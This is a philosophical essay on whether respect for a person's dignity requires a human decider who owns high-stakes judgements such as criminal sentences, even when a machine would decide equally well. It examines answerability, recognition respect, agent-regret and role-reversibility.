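# Bearing the Moral Weight of a Decision: Whether Dignity Requires a Human Agent to Own High-Stakes Judgements

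## Why would it matter who decides, if the decision is the same?

Courts, hospitals, insurers and armies make decisions that can change or end a person's life, and machines can now take over some of them. Most worries about this concern mistakes. A smaller group of philosophers hold that a moral agent ought to make such decisions even if a machine would make them just as well. A moral agent is a being that can grasp moral reasons, act on them and bear responsibility for what it does. In their view, a human being has to own the decision, which means making the judgement their own, aware of what it means for the person affected, and standing behind it afterwards. They regard this as part of respecting the affected person's dignity, the equal worth of every human being.

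Suppose a jury has convicted a defendant of a serious assault, and the law allows any sentence from eight to fifteen years. A careful judge reads the file, hears both lawyers and the defendant, and settles on twelve years. In a second version of the case, the court feeds the same file and speeches to a machine, which also produces a sentence of twelve years, and a clerk reads it out. The defendant serves the same time in the same prison and gets the same written reasons. But in the second version, no human has considered whether he, in particular, should lose twelve years of his life.

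The claim is that something is missing from the second courtroom. The defendant's complaint is about who or what decided his sentence. He has no complaint about its length, since the judge would have chosen it too.

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Christine Susienka (2026) argues most directly that letting a machine make certain decisions would itself be an injustice, even if human experts agreed that it had decided correctly. Susienka has in mind the decisions judges make about defendants, doctors make about patients, and insurers make when they refuse to pay for a life-saving treatment. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the Oxford legal philosopher John Tasioulas (2023) defends a similar but weaker claim about judges. Tasioulas thinks it is valuable in itself to face a decider who can answer for the decision, but leaves open how much that value weighs against better results.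 Susienka borrows from earlier, similar arguments about killing by autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human choosing each one.

The question is less hypothetical in 2026 than it once was. American courts use a program called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Nobody intended it to be used on its own, but Susienka reports that it frequently is. Backlogs add pressure to go further, and Tasioulas cites 30 million waiting court cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. In *Commentary on John Tasioulas* (2024), Justice Kristina Stern found courts internationally willing to use AI for administration and access to justice, but in most places she also found a strong belief that AI should not replace the judge's decision, "at least for the present". Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior English judge, discussed the question in speeches in 2026. Baum, Kiener and colleagues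 point out in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that AI agents plan and carry out long chains of actions, so there may be no single moment at which a person could step in and decide.

### Four other complaints, and how to set them aside

The claim is meant to apply even to an unbiased machine, though people often take it for a complaint about bias. That complaint has some basis. For example, COMPAS has wrongly marked black defendants as likely to reoffend more often than white defendants, and has wrongly marked white defendants as unlikely to reoffend more often than black defendants, though its owner disputes many of the criticisms. But a machine whose errors did not follow race would resolve the complaint, and the second courtroom could use such a machine.

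The claim isn't about accuracy either, since on accuracy alone the machine might well do better. The American asylum system assigns applications to judges at random, and Tasioulas relays a finding that one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent. An applicant assigned to the stricter judge would have good reason to prefer an algorithm.

The lack of an explanation is harder to separate from the lack of an owner, because a person who owns a decision can usually explain it. A program that researchers trained to tell wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background of the pictures. A defendant would want to know that no similarly irrelevant detail had influenced his twelve-year sentence. Tasioulas considers a court that uses an old-fashioned expert system, with rules that anyone can read in plain language, and assumes that the legal grounds it prints really are the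 ones that produced the sentence. He still finds a difference between the machine and a human judge. In his view, the machine has not committed itself to the law, or to this sentence as the one the law supports, because it cannot stand back from the options and commit itself to anything.

The remaining possible answer is blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine does harm and no one can fairly be blamed. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes his explanation that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions". This gap opens when something goes wrong. In the twelve-year case nothing has gone wrong, at least with the sentence, so there is no error to blame anyone for. Susienka distinguishes the responsibility gap from what Susienka calls the "moral gap" because the moral gap remains even when the decision is correct.

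The equal-accuracy assumption sets all four complaints aside by supposing, for argument's sake, that the machine decides as correctly and fairly as the human would. It works like the control in an experiment. If the machine were worse, anybody could object to it on ordinary grounds, and no one could tell whether the absence of a human mattered as well. If the machine were better, the gain might hide a real loss. With the outcomes equal, any remaining objection must be about who or what decided. The assumption has to cover the whole run of cases, because a machine that arrived at twelve years by luck would invite the ordinary complaint that it is unreliable.

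Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, takes the opposing view. He would in principle let machines replace judges once the machines' written judgments persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judgments do. His motto, which Tasioulas quotes, is "what matters is the result, not the process". Given the assumption, anyone who accepts this motto must say that the two courtrooms are equally good, and that the machine's courtroom is better if it is cheaper.

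Tasioulas replies with the choice of a life partner. Most people want to make that choice themselves, even if a benevolent parent or a government data analyst would choose better. The example shows that the way people reach a decision can matter apart from the result. It shows less about sentencing, because people choosing a partner want to make a decision about their own lives, while someone else always decides a defendant's sentence. The defendant needs some reason to care which other party decides.

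Susienka assumes a machine that decides as fairly as the human would, without predicting that one will exist. The designers of any such system must choose which errors to tolerate. A bank, for instance, may tune its credit model to keep out risky borrowers and accept that it will turn away some safe ones. Such choices have no neutral answer, so "as fairly as the human would" already depends on a judgement about what fairness is. This is a reason to doubt that anyone will ever build the machine in the second courtroom, but the thought experiment requires only that it be conceivable.

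### Answerability and accountability

Responsibility can matter even when blame is not the issue, because the word covers at least two things. On a common definition, given in *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025), an agent is accountable to a forum if the forum can request information about what the agent did, discuss it with the agent, and impose a sanction. For the twelve-year case, it helps to separate these elements. Here, someone is *accountable* if they are open to blame, sanction or liability when something goes wrong. They are *answerable* if others can properly ask them to justify a decision and they can reply with the reasons that produced it.

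Someone can be answerable for a decision without being very accountable for it, and the reverse is also possible. In most common-law countries a litigant cannot sue a judge over a ruling, even a bad one, so the judge has little accountability in this sense. The judge is still answerable, because the defendant can demand to know why he got twelve years and not ten, and the judge can explain the reasoning that settled the number. A software company might be in the opposite position. Its contract could require it to pay for every wrongful sentence, even if nobody at the company could explain why this defendant got twelve years.

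Answerability therefore matters even when the decision is right, whereas accountability mostly does not. Tasioulas notes that people value an answerable judge even when they disagree, sometimes vehemently, with the ruling. A litigant with a hopeless case may still want to be heard in court.

An obvious reply is that some human is always answerable for the machine's decisions, because officials chose to install it and engineers chose its training data. Baum and colleagues argue that the person who sets an AI agent's rules is answerable for what it goes on to do, whether or not that person was at fault, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. Tasioulas accepts that humans remain answerable for the system, and calls the point "vitally important", but finds this kind of answerability too diffuse. The official who bought the sentencing machine owes an explanation of the purchase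 to everyone it will ever sentence, as a group. If asked about the defendant's twelve years, the official could only read out the machine's reasons, which were never the official's own. This description seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the defendant should mind. People who think he should mind usually appeal to dignity.

### Dignity and two kinds of respect

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003), "dignity" referred until the last century or so to the high social standing of aristocrats, bishops and people in powerful offices. Immanuel Kant gave the word's newer sense its standard form in the eighteenth century. He held that every person has dignity, an inner worth that does not depend on rank, usefulness or good behaviour, and that nothing can buy or replace.

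Both meanings of dignity apply in a courtroom. In *Is human dignity the ground of human rights?*, den Hartogh describes a young Muslim lawyer in the Netherlands who refused to stand when the judges came in, on the ground that all human beings have equal dignity. Den Hartogh agrees that they have equal dignity as human beings, but answers that judges may have a further dignity that comes with the office.

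Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, use the distinction to argue that AI mainly threatens social dignity, since judges may lose standing if machines do the sentencing, whereas no technology can reduce intrinsic worth. The defendant in the second courtroom has next to no social standing to lose, so the claim about his dignity must concern his intrinsic worth. That claim requires only that someone fail to respect his worth, not that the machine reduce it. Tamez and Symons allow that such a failure is possible. Their example is handing old or infirm people over to robots for care, which arguably fails to honour their dignity even if it makes them more comfortable.

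Moralists say that everyone is entitled to respect, yet people also say that a person can deserve or fail to deserve it. In his 1977 article "Two Kinds of Respect", the American philosopher Stephen Darwall explained this by arguing that the word "respect" refers to two attitudes.

*Appraisal respect* is thinking well of someone for their character or excellence at something, as when a person respects a colleague for her honesty. It comes in degrees, and people can lose it. *Recognition respect* is giving some fact its proper weight when deciding what to do. Lingle's *Rethinking Respect* gives the example of respecting another person's decision, which one can do while thinking it foolish. Recognition respect for persons means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person, whatever their merits. Ryan's *Dignity as recognition respect* (2026) quotes Darwall's claim that persons are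 entitled to have others "take seriously and weigh appropriately the fact that they are persons".

The judge in the twelve-year case may have no appraisal respect for a man who beat a stranger, but still owes him recognition respect, which has to show in how the judge decides.

At this point a sceptic may feel that the argument no longer involves "dignity", and that this is just as well. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in a 2003 *British Medical Journal* editorial that dignity is "a useless concept" in medical ethics. As the President's Council on Bioethics summarises her reasoning in *Human Dignity and Bioethics*, people sometimes use the word as a slogan in place of an argument, and when they do mean something by it, they are repeating a principle that already has a name. Talk of dying with dignity, for example, means only that patients should decide for themselves about life-sustaining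 treatment.

The editorial drew many replies, and *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020), a review of the debate, found that some of them attacked positions Macklin had not taken. Den Hartogh, a more careful critic, thinks the word has a fairly clear meaning, an elevated status that calls for deference, but he accepts much of her case. In his view, people's rights come from their interests and capacities, and saying that they also have dignity adds no further ground for those rights.

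Defenders of the claim can concede the word "dignity" to Macklin. By her own account, where the word means anything, it means respect for persons or for their autonomy, and respect for persons is all they need. Ryan, for a different purpose, similarly reads the demand to treat gravely ill infants "with dignity" as a demand for recognition respect. The claim then becomes that whoever decides that a person will lose twelve years of freedom must, in deciding, give weight to the fact that this is a person, and that if only a machine decides, nobody has done this.

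This version is clearer but also easier to attack. People sometimes use "respect" to mean only behaviour. A driver respects the speed limit by staying under it, whatever the driver is thinking. Lingle observes that one can usually respect other people's rights in the same way, just by acting correctly. If that is all the respect a defendant can demand, a machine can provide it by handing down the right sentence. The claim therefore needs the more demanding reading, on which respect lies in the decider's deliberation. Darwall's definition favours that reading because it involves weighing a fact, but a definition cannot show that the defendant is entitled to that kind of respect. Ryan concedes that recognition respect does not by itself determine which facts matter morally, so something else has to.

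Den Hartogh warns that convention often determines what counts as a sign of respect, and that people who care too much about the sign may sacrifice real goods to it, as when someone refuses to donate organs after death because donation seems to treat the body as a thing. Under the equal-accuracy assumption, the warning does not apply, because the defendant loses nothing by having a human judge. But if the machine is the better judge, insisting on a human means that some defendants serve years they should not have served.

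## What does it take to own a decision?

If respect for the defendant lies in how the judge decides, a good judge must do something that a clerk with a printout does not. Susienka expands the idea of making a judgement one's own to include carrying it out, telling the person about it, and confronting its consequences. Someone could do some of these things without the others, so it is easier to test each part separately.

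### The parts of ownership

To own a decision, a person first needs *the power to decide otherwise*. The law in the twelve-year case allows anything from eight to fifteen years, and if the judge had thought ten years right, the defendant would have got ten. If a statute had fixed twelve years for every serious assault, the legislature would have decided the length, and she would own little more than the decision to apply the statute. She can have power over the result without feeling torn. Michael Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, quotes the sociologist Max Weber on the politician who finally says "Here I stand; I can do no other." His conscience leaves him one option, but the result still depends on him, and few people own a decision more fully.

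She also needs to *grasp what the decision means for this person*. Suppose the defendant has a four-year-old daughter, who will be sixteen when he comes out. A judge who has only compared his file with similar ones may decide on twelve years without thinking about the daughter. Susienka objects that a statistical system would judge someone by their zip code or their parents' actions, which amounts to a report on "people like me in certain limited respects". But knowing about the daughter isn't enough, since a sadistic judge could fully understand the loss of those years together and enjoy it. Recognition respect requires the judge to treat that loss as a reason against each further year, even if she concludes that other reasons outweigh it.

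Owning a decision also requires *endorsement*. The judge concludes that twelve years is the sentence to impose, and imposes it as her own conclusion. She doesn't have to think the law is ideal. Susienka adopts the legal scholar Norman Spaulding's idea that, in a free society, any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. A judge who finds the eight-year minimum too harsh can still endorse imposing it, because she accepts her office and the legal system on the whole. If she can't endorse even that, she can step down from the case. An official who signs a recommendation without judging it hasn't endorsed it.

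*Readiness to justify the decision to the person* is the judge's side of answerability. Even if the defendant never asks why he got twelve years, the judge's readiness to tell him is a check on how she decides, because some reasons are hard to say to a man's face. If she added two years because the local paper had called her soft, she would probably not want to explain that to him.

The hardest part to pin down is *being left with something to carry afterwards*. Susienka observes that people who make high-stakes decisions are often "freighted with the significance of their choices" even when they decide rightly, and thinks there may be good reason for concern about those who are not. It is not obvious what a judge has to carry when she did nothing wrong and would do the same again. Philosophers who write about taking responsibility mostly discuss other cases. Boll (2024), in *The Pluralist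 View of Taking Responsibility*, lists the puzzles that have drawn recent interest: accidents for which nobody was at fault, other people's actions, the results of AI systems, historical injustices and plain wrongdoing. A judge who passes a correct sentence fits none of these, though four well-known discussions cover similar cases.

### What is there to carry when the decision was right?

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child. *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman, 2014) retells the case with a driver who is sober, attentive and travelling at a safe speed when the child darts out in front of him, so he is not at fault. Williams still expected the driver to feel something that a bystander would not, which he called *agent-regret*. The driver regrets that he killed the child, whereas a bystander regrets that the child died. Agent-regret also differs from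 guilt, which is a response to wrongdoing.

In *Bernard Williams on regarding one's own action purely externally*, Wojtowicz explains how Williams used insurance to show the difference between ordinary regret and agent-regret. Someone with ordinary regret would be satisfied if an insurer compensated the family, but someone with agent-regret would still want to do something for them personally. Williams thought that people can also take an "external" view of their own actions, regretting them only as they might regret anyone else's. Wojtowicz gives the example of Maddie, who smashes a friend's vase through no fault of her own and says it's a shame it got smashed. She knows she did it and may even offer to pay, but she attaches no importance to having been the one who did it.

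In *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect*, Wojtowicz discusses a real driver, given the name Patricia, who hit and killed a motorcyclist when the sun blinded her. Wojtowicz treats her as faultless for the sake of argument. Patricia grew impatient with friends who kept telling her it was "just an accident". "I hit him!" she said. "Why does nobody understand this?" Wojtowicz suggests that her friends, while trying to be kind, were treating the death as something that merely happened through her, as if she were not an agent.

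A judge could take Maddie's view of a sentence she had handed down herself, remarking over lunch that a man got twelve years this morning in the tone she would use about a colleague's case. Williams's distinction identifies what would be missing, but the emotion he described fits her less well than it fits the lorry driver, who never meant to hurt anyone. Susan Wolf's *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2001) describes agent-regret as accompanying a wish that things had been otherwise. The judge meant the defendant to go to prison for twelve years, and if the sentence was right, she has no reason to wish she had chosen another. She can wish that he had never attacked the stranger, or that the law offered something better than prison, but so could anyone who read about the case.

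Walzer's politician, unlike the lorry driver, acts on purpose. Elected on a promise to end a colonial war, he flies to the colonial capital to negotiate. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings there, set to go off within twenty-four hours, and his forces hold a rebel leader who probably knows where the bombs are. The politician believes that torture is always wrong, but he orders the man tortured to save the people in the buildings. Walzer thinks this may be exactly the right thing to do in utilitarian terms, but that it still leaves the politician guilty of a moral crime. He says the politician has dirty hands, a phrase he took from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. For Walzer, the politician's willingness to acknowledge his guilt and bear it is the only evidence he can give that he is a moral man as well as a politician.

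Walzer also describes a milder case that is closer to the idea of ownership. A candidate can win an important election only by promising school-building contracts to a dishonest local party boss. Walzer hopes the candidate will make the deal, "precisely because he has scruples about it." A defendant might likewise want to be sentenced by someone who finds it hard to take away twelve years of a man's life, even if a more casual judge would give him the same sentence.

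But dirty hands require a wrong, and a judge who passes a correct sentence commits none. Walzer applies this limit to firing squads, some of which load a few rifles with blanks so that no member knows whether he is one of the killers. If the execution is justified, Walzer finds the trick "perfectly justifiable" and is glad when it works, because it spares an innocent man guilt he doesn't deserve. On this reasoning, the judge has nothing to feel guilty about, and anyone who can relieve her guilt should do so.

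The firing squad is a difficult case for Susienka, who thinks that recognition respect fails when the weight of a decision is so diffuse that nobody acknowledges carrying it. The blanks come close to doing this, since they let each soldier doubt that he fired a fatal shot. The best reply seems to be that the squad only carries out a decision. The judge who passed the death sentence knows that it was hers, and as long as she owns it, the blanks are acceptable. A court in which no one could tell who had passed the sentence would be much harder to defend.

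St Augustine's melancholy soldier, whom Walzer mentions only to set aside, is a better model for the judge than the politician is. The soldier has no doubt that his side is in the right, but he still sees the killing he does for it as terrible. Augustine did not think such killing was wrong, but he thought a good man would be sad about it. Walzer is surely right that this is too little for a torturer, but it may be about right for a judge. Augustine's view leaves open whether she has to be sad or only has to see that there is something to be sad about.

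Wolf separates the burden from guilt more carefully. In Wolf's version of the lorry case, two drivers have put off having their brakes checked, which makes an accident slightly more likely. A child runs in front of one of them and dies, and the other gets home safely. Wolf holds that they deserve equal blame, since they were equally negligent and differed only in luck. The unlucky driver might reason the same way, admitting that he should have had his brakes checked but concluding that he is no worse than the thousands of people who are equally careless every day. He may be right, and he may even blame himself by the right amount. Wolf still finds him appalling, because the driver thinks of the child's death as having relatively little to do with him.

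He lacks what Wolf calls a virtue with no name. People who have it are willing to answer for what they do, and take a generous view of what counts as their doing. They offer to pay for a vase they broke even when it's unclear that they were at fault. Like other virtues, this one can be overdone. Wolf thinks the unlucky driver ought to feel terrible at first, and that his friends ought to try to talk him out of feeling that way. Similarly, a judge who still lies awake over a correct sentence a year later does not own it any better than one who has begun to sleep again.

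This is closer to what a correct decision calls for, because the fault Wolf finds is detachment, and a person can be detached from something they did rightly. It still doesn't fully fit, because Wolf's virtue extends responsibility beyond what a person willed, and the judge willed the twelve years. She needs the virtue only for the sentence's unintended effects, such as the daughter's difficulties at school or an attack by another prisoner. Wolf also justifies the virtue partly as a kind of generosity, which means giving more than justice requires. If the court *owes* the defendant a judge who owns the decision, she isn't being generous by owning it. Wolf's other justification is that people who cut themselves off from their effects on the world live less fully in it, but living more fully benefits the judge and gives the defendant no claim.

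In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2012), the philosopher David Enoch distinguishes being responsible for something from taking responsibility for it. He argues that people can make themselves responsible for some things by an act of will, and that they sometimes have a moral duty to do so. No one alive today can become responsible for Thomas Jefferson's ownership of slaves, because it is too far removed from anything they do. People are already responsible for their own actions, without having to declare it. What Enoch calls the penumbra of agency lies between these cases, and may include the actions of one's country or young children and the uncontrolled consequences of one's own actions. People are not responsible for these things until they take responsibility for them. Enoch takes the lorry driver's case to show that the driver has a duty to take responsibility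 for the death, not that he was already responsible for it.

The sentence lies at the core of the judge's agency. She is responsible for it whether or not she acknowledges it, so Enoch's power to take responsibility makes no difference in her case. It could make a difference in the machine's courtroom, where an official might take responsibility for a sentence the machine had chosen. If Enoch is right, and if the machine's choices fall within the penumbra of the official's agency, the official would then really be responsible, though taking responsibility afterwards cannot change how the sentence came about.

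The judge's burden, then, is neither guilt nor quite agent-regret. In *Taking Responsibility*, Sliwa suggests a less emotional way to think of it, arguing that taking responsibility for a wrong is different from blaming oneself for it. A wrong creates new duties, such as apologising, making amends and responding to the victim's upset, and taking responsibility means owning these consequences. A correct sentence creates no duty to apologise, but it seems to change what the judge owes the man she sentenced. Because of what she did to him, she should explain it if he asks, hear him out if he is angry, and do what she can if it later turns out that she was mistaken. She had no such duties to him before the case came to her, and her colleagues still have none.

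### The clerk, the panel and the cold judge

Suppose that a clerk weeps while reading out a twelve-year prison sentence chosen by a machine. The clerk has noticed the defendant's daughter in the public gallery and understands better than anyone what the sentence will mean to her. Hieronymi (2019) points out that calling someone responsible for something can mean that they caused it or that it was their job. Reading out the sentence is the clerk's job, and the reading may even give the sentence its legal effect. But the clerk had no say in its length, and if the clerk refuses to read it, somebody else will.

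The clerk can still take some responsibility. *Responsibility beyond Control* argues that people can take forward-looking responsibility for things that remain outside their control. The clerk might resolve to see that the defendant's appeal papers arrive on time and that his daughter gets to visit. This would be admirable, and it might help the defendant more than anything else that happens to him in court. But it would not give him what he got in the judge's courtroom, because the person who cares about him still did not make the decision. Deep feeling is therefore not enough to own a decision.

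If a panel of twelve sentences a man to twelve years in prison, each member is responsible for the whole sentence, because each voted for all twelve years. Their responsibility resembles a loan that several people have guaranteed together, where the bank can demand the full sum from any one of them. The decision has twelve owners if the members understand this, but it may have none if each feels only a twelfth responsible, since that share is small enough for anyone to forget.

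The panel raises a difficulty for the requirement that whoever owns a decision had the power to decide otherwise. If all twelve members vote for the twelve-year sentence and seven votes would have been enough, each member can truthfully say that the defendant would have received the same sentence without their vote. It would be strange to conclude that nobody decided. The requirement has to be looser for groups, so that a member's judgement must be part of what settles the result, even if it could not have changed the result alone. A member who voted for eight years and lost does not own the twelve-year sentence, though that member may have to answer for serving on the panel.

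The way the panel combines its views also matters. If six members write down nine years, the other six write down fifteen, and the chair announces the average, the defendant gets twelve years even though no member thinks that is the right sentence. Every member had some power, and each may have thought hard about him and his daughter, but none has endorsed the result. The panel could remedy this by considering the twelve-year sentence itself and asking whether they are prepared to impose it. Without that step, the panel is surprisingly close to the machine, even though all its members are human.

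The cold judge is the hardest of these cases. She reads the file carefully and understands that the defendant will miss his daughter's childhood, which she counts against a longer sentence. She settles on twelve years, means it, and will explain it to him for as long as he likes. But she feels nothing, during the hearing or afterwards. She clearly has the power to decide, endorses her decision and is ready to justify it. Whether she fully grasps what she is doing to him, and whether she carries anything away from it, depends on whether those require feeling.

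### Is feeling essential?

Susienka is ambiguous about whether owning a decision requires feeling. Susienka says that making a life-changing decision about somebody "ought not leave us cold" and that bearing its weight is partly an emotional state, which suggests that the cold judge falls short. But Susienka also says that there might be good reason for concern about a decider who felt nothing, and this could be because the absence of feeling is a symptom of something else.

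The best argument that owning a decision requires feeling starts from Wolf's detached driver. His beliefs are true and he may blame himself to the right degree, so a mistaken judgement isn't what appals people about him. The cold judge looks similar. If her beliefs and conduct are in order and something still seems to be missing, feeling is the obvious candidate. She also felt nothing as she watched a man say goodbye to his four-year-old, so people doubt that she understands what she has done to him, much as they doubt that somebody who never laughs has got the joke.

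The other side can accept that the doubt is reasonable but deny that it is decisive. An editor can still understand a joke on the fortieth reading, when it is no longer amusing. Feelings also vary with sleep, temperament and caseload. If feeling were part of what a court owes a defendant, a man whose judge was numb with flu would suffer an injustice, while a man given the same sentence by the same judge a day later would not, although she had reasoned equally well about both. It is hard to believe that a defendant's dignity depends on how his judge feels that day.

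Visible suffering doesn't reliably show that someone owns a decision either. Walzer distrusts the leader who sends others to their deaths and lets everyone know how heavy his heart is, since "he himself fixes the price he pays". Walzer suspects such people of masochism, hypocrisy or both, but admits that the suspicion is often unfair. A judge who dwells on her own distress over a sentence has also, at least for the moment, stopped thinking about the man who has to serve it.

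Wojtowicz proposes that people who take an external view of their action may differ from people who don't in what they identify with or care about. This suggests a way to tell the cold judge from the detached one, since a judge can care without feeling a pang when she passes sentence. Five years later, the cold judge might get a letter with evidence that a witness had made the attack sound far worse than it was. If she remarks that this is unfortunate and that the state will no doubt compensate the man she sentenced, she is talking like Maddie about the vase, and she probably never owned the sentence. If she drops what she is doing and finds out who has the power to reopen the case, she owned the sentence all along, however calm she was when she passed it.

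This makes feeling a good sign of ownership, since most people who cared this much would feel something. Perhaps no human being could have this concern and *never* feel anything. If so, the cold judge is only hypothetical, and the two sides disagree about very little. Even so, the defendant has reason to want the judge's concern, and her feelings matter to him mainly as evidence of it.

As a working definition, a decider owns a decision about a person when the decider's own judgement settles it, alone or together with others who have each judged the whole question. In making that judgement, the decider understands what the decision will mean for this person, gives that weight, and endorses the result as the one to impose. The decider is ready to justify the decision to the person with the reasons that produced it. Afterwards, the decider still treats it as their own, which includes caring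 whether it was right and doing what they can if it was wrong.

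## Why might the person affected be owed a decider who owns the decision?

A judge may be better for owning her decisions, but that alone doesn't entitle a defendant to such a judge, just as he isn't entitled to one with a kind voice because he would like it. If the court does owe him a judge who owns the decision, he has grounds for complaint when a machine decides instead, even if his sentence would be twelve years either way. Susienka bases this complaint on respect, Tasioulas bases it on the idea that courts should treat people as beings who can follow reasons, and another argument bases it on equality among citizens.

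### The argument from respect

Susienka's argument rests on five premises:

1. All persons are entitled to recognition respect, simply because they are human moral agents.
2. Decisions that reach the core of someone's life call for it especially.
3. People who make such a decision show this respect only if a moral agent sees the person affected as a particular individual and an equal, and takes up the decision as their own.
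4. Doctors and judges already owe this to their patients and defendants because of their roles.
5. A machine is not the kind of agent that can do it.

If all five claims are true, a court that lets a machine decide a sentence denies the defendant recognition respect, even if the machine decides correctly. The fifth claim depends on what machines can do, which is a separate question, so we can assume it for now and examine the other four.

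Even a traffic warden owes a driver recognition respect, but the stakes affect how much that respect requires. Giving someone's personhood its proper weight takes little when the decision is about a parking fine and a great deal when it is about twelve years of his life. Susienka also stresses the defendant's vulnerability. He is in the judge's power at what may be one of the worst moments of his life, and people let one another down if they look away from someone in that position. Susienka expects the decisions that need protecting to be mainly about liberty, health and relationships, but wants public debate to settle which ones they are.

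According to the premise about roles, a judge has duties of justice and respect to this defendant, as a doctor has duties of care to her own patients. Everyone in a courtroom can therefore tell who should be responsible for the decision, whereas in the usual responsibility gap nobody can. Judges have duties to victims too, as Susienka notes, so the stranger whom the defendant attacked may have a similar claim. Handing the decision to a machine takes the judge out of a relationship that already exists. Similarly, if a woman's oldest friend pays a charming stranger to visit her in hospital, she may have a better afternoon and still feel let down, because her friend should have come.

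But this premise supports less than it seems to. It gives the defendant a complaint against a judge who secretly lets a machine write her sentences. But legislatures help define what judges do, and if one gave all sentencing to machines, judges would no longer have the duty. Susienka thinks such a change would demean these roles and flatten the relationships that go with them. That may be a good reason to keep the roles as they are, but it can't rest on duties the change would abolish. The defendant needs a claim that also holds against the legislature, and only the third premise could provide one.

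Susienka argues that a court could treat everyone the same, by subjecting them all to the same unbiased machine, without anyone recognising the defendant as a moral equal. The distinction is real, since a ticket dispenser also treats all customers the same. But people do accept some impersonal procedures even when lives are at stake. A draft lottery can send a young man to war without anyone considering whether he in particular should go, and he would hardly feel better if an official had picked him personally.

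The best answer is that a lottery passes no judgement on him. Nobody claims that he should go rather than his neighbour, which is why the procedure is fair. A court that sentences a defendant to twelve years does claim that he deserves them, and an insurer that refuses to pay claims that the patient's case does not justify the treatment. The third premise is therefore more plausible if it covers only decisions that pass judgement on a person. That still leaves unexplained why such a judgement must come from someone who can mean it, and Tasioulas has more to offer on that point than Susienka does.

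### The argument from reasons

Tasioulas begins with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. Slave doctors, who mostly treat slaves, rush from one patient to the next and prescribe by trial and error, without listening or explaining. The doctor who treats free citizens investigates where the illness came from, discusses it with patients and their friends, and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. Tasioulas compares the slave doctor's trial and error to machine learning. The passage doesn't isolate the point at issue, because Plato's speakers think the free doctor's method is better all round, not just more respectful. But it does show that having a human decider is not enough, since the slave doctor is also human.

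On this view, courts should be more like the free doctor because of what law is for. Tasioulas starts from a narrow idea of the rule of law, which owes much to the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. Laws should be general, public, clear, consistent, fairly stable and possible to obey. They should not be retroactive, and officials should follow them. People can then take the law into account when deciding what to do. The rule of law thereby respects their *rational autonomy*, the capacity to step back from one's desires and habits, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and act on the result. Fuller called departures from the rule of law "an affront to man's dignity as a responsible agent". Tasioulas then asks whether a decider must have rational autonomy to respect it fully in others, and argues that replacing judges with machines would undermine explainability, answerability and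 reciprocity.

*Explainability* can fail in four ways. There may be no explanation available, because a company keeps its program secret or its own engineers don't understand it. The explanation may be one that only engineers can follow. An explanation that everyone can follow may still be of the wrong kind. A system called Lex Machina apparently predicts the results of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do. It uses facts about more than 100,000 past cases, such as the names of the judges and law firms and the value of the claims. If a court used it to decide cases, a losing company could learn exactly why it had lost, but the reason would have nothing to do with patent law. Finally, a machine might produce sound legal reasons that played no part in the result. Volokh accepts this, asking only that an AI judge give reasons that support its decision. Tasioulas calls such reasons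 "fool's gold" because they don't show that the law had anything to do with the outcome.

A better machine could solve all four problems, as the expert system that Tasioulas imagines does with its plain-language rules. A defendant who cares only about explanations therefore has no reason to insist on a human.

The expert system still lacks *answerability*, because only someone who can commit herself to the law, and to the sentence she passes under it, can answer for that sentence as her own. Tasioulas cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that the offenders Dhami has worked with prefer a human judge to an algorithm, even knowing that the human might make more mistakes. Dhami would choose the algorithm, but Tasioulas thinks the offenders have a point, because part of what they want is respect as rational agents. They may also have hoped that a human judge would be more lenient,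 and their preference doesn't show that a court must give them one.

*Reciprocity* comes closest to explaining why the court would owe the defendant an answerable judge. When citizens guide their conduct by the law and officials guide their decisions by the same law, each side recognises the other as able to act on reasons. Tasioulas finds this relationship both among human beings in general and among members of a political community, and regards juries as an attempt to extend it to people without legal training. In a trial it takes the form of a conversation in which the parties argue that they acted lawfully and the judge gives reasons that show how the court treated their arguments. Reciprocity has less value, and may have none, if the law is grossly unjust or if judges' decisions systematically depart from it.

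Tasioulas presents reciprocity as valuable and doesn't say that it is owed, but his account suggests that it is. The state told the defendant in advance not to attack people and expected him to act on that. When he didn't, it brought him to court to answer for it, which it could do only because he can understand reasons. If the state demands an answer from him on that ground, it can hardly deny that he may demand one in return from someone able to give it. This is a better reason than any in Susienka's article for thinking that a judgement about a person must come from someone who means it. The argument fits criminal courts best. No one has called a patient to account for being ill, so a hospital that lets a machine choose her treatment isn't refusing her something it has demanded from her.

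One might object that real judges seldom live up to this. Their reasoning can be as opaque as a machine's, and their published explanations are often rationalisations after the fact. Tasioulas thinks that how far this is true needs investigating, but holds that human judging has value simply because it *could* realise these ideals, which makes it a fitting object of hope. Hope seems poor consolation for a man whose judge hasn't read his file. But unlike a man sentenced by a machine, he can complain that his judge failed him, because she could and should have done better by him.

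### A judge who could have been the defendant

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect objections based on machines' mistakes to weaken as the technology improves, so they look for a more lasting argument. They hold that in a democracy, the people who make decisions should themselves be vulnerable to the effects of such decisions, so that the judge and the defendant could always have changed places. They call this *role-reversibility*. Owning the decision is not enough to meet this requirement, because the judge must also be someone who could have been the defendant.

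In a 2019 review for the online journal Jotwell, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale quotes the article on what the judge and the defendant should each be able to say. The judge should be able to say that citizens have placed these limits on themselves, and that today another citizen happens to be the one who must answer to them. The defendant should be able to say that citizens run this process themselves, and that today another citizen happens to be running it. Neither statement makes sense if the judge is a machine, which has no liberty to lose. Pasquale adds that courts owe people a hearing before someone who can understand "on a visceral level" the boredom and violence of prison.

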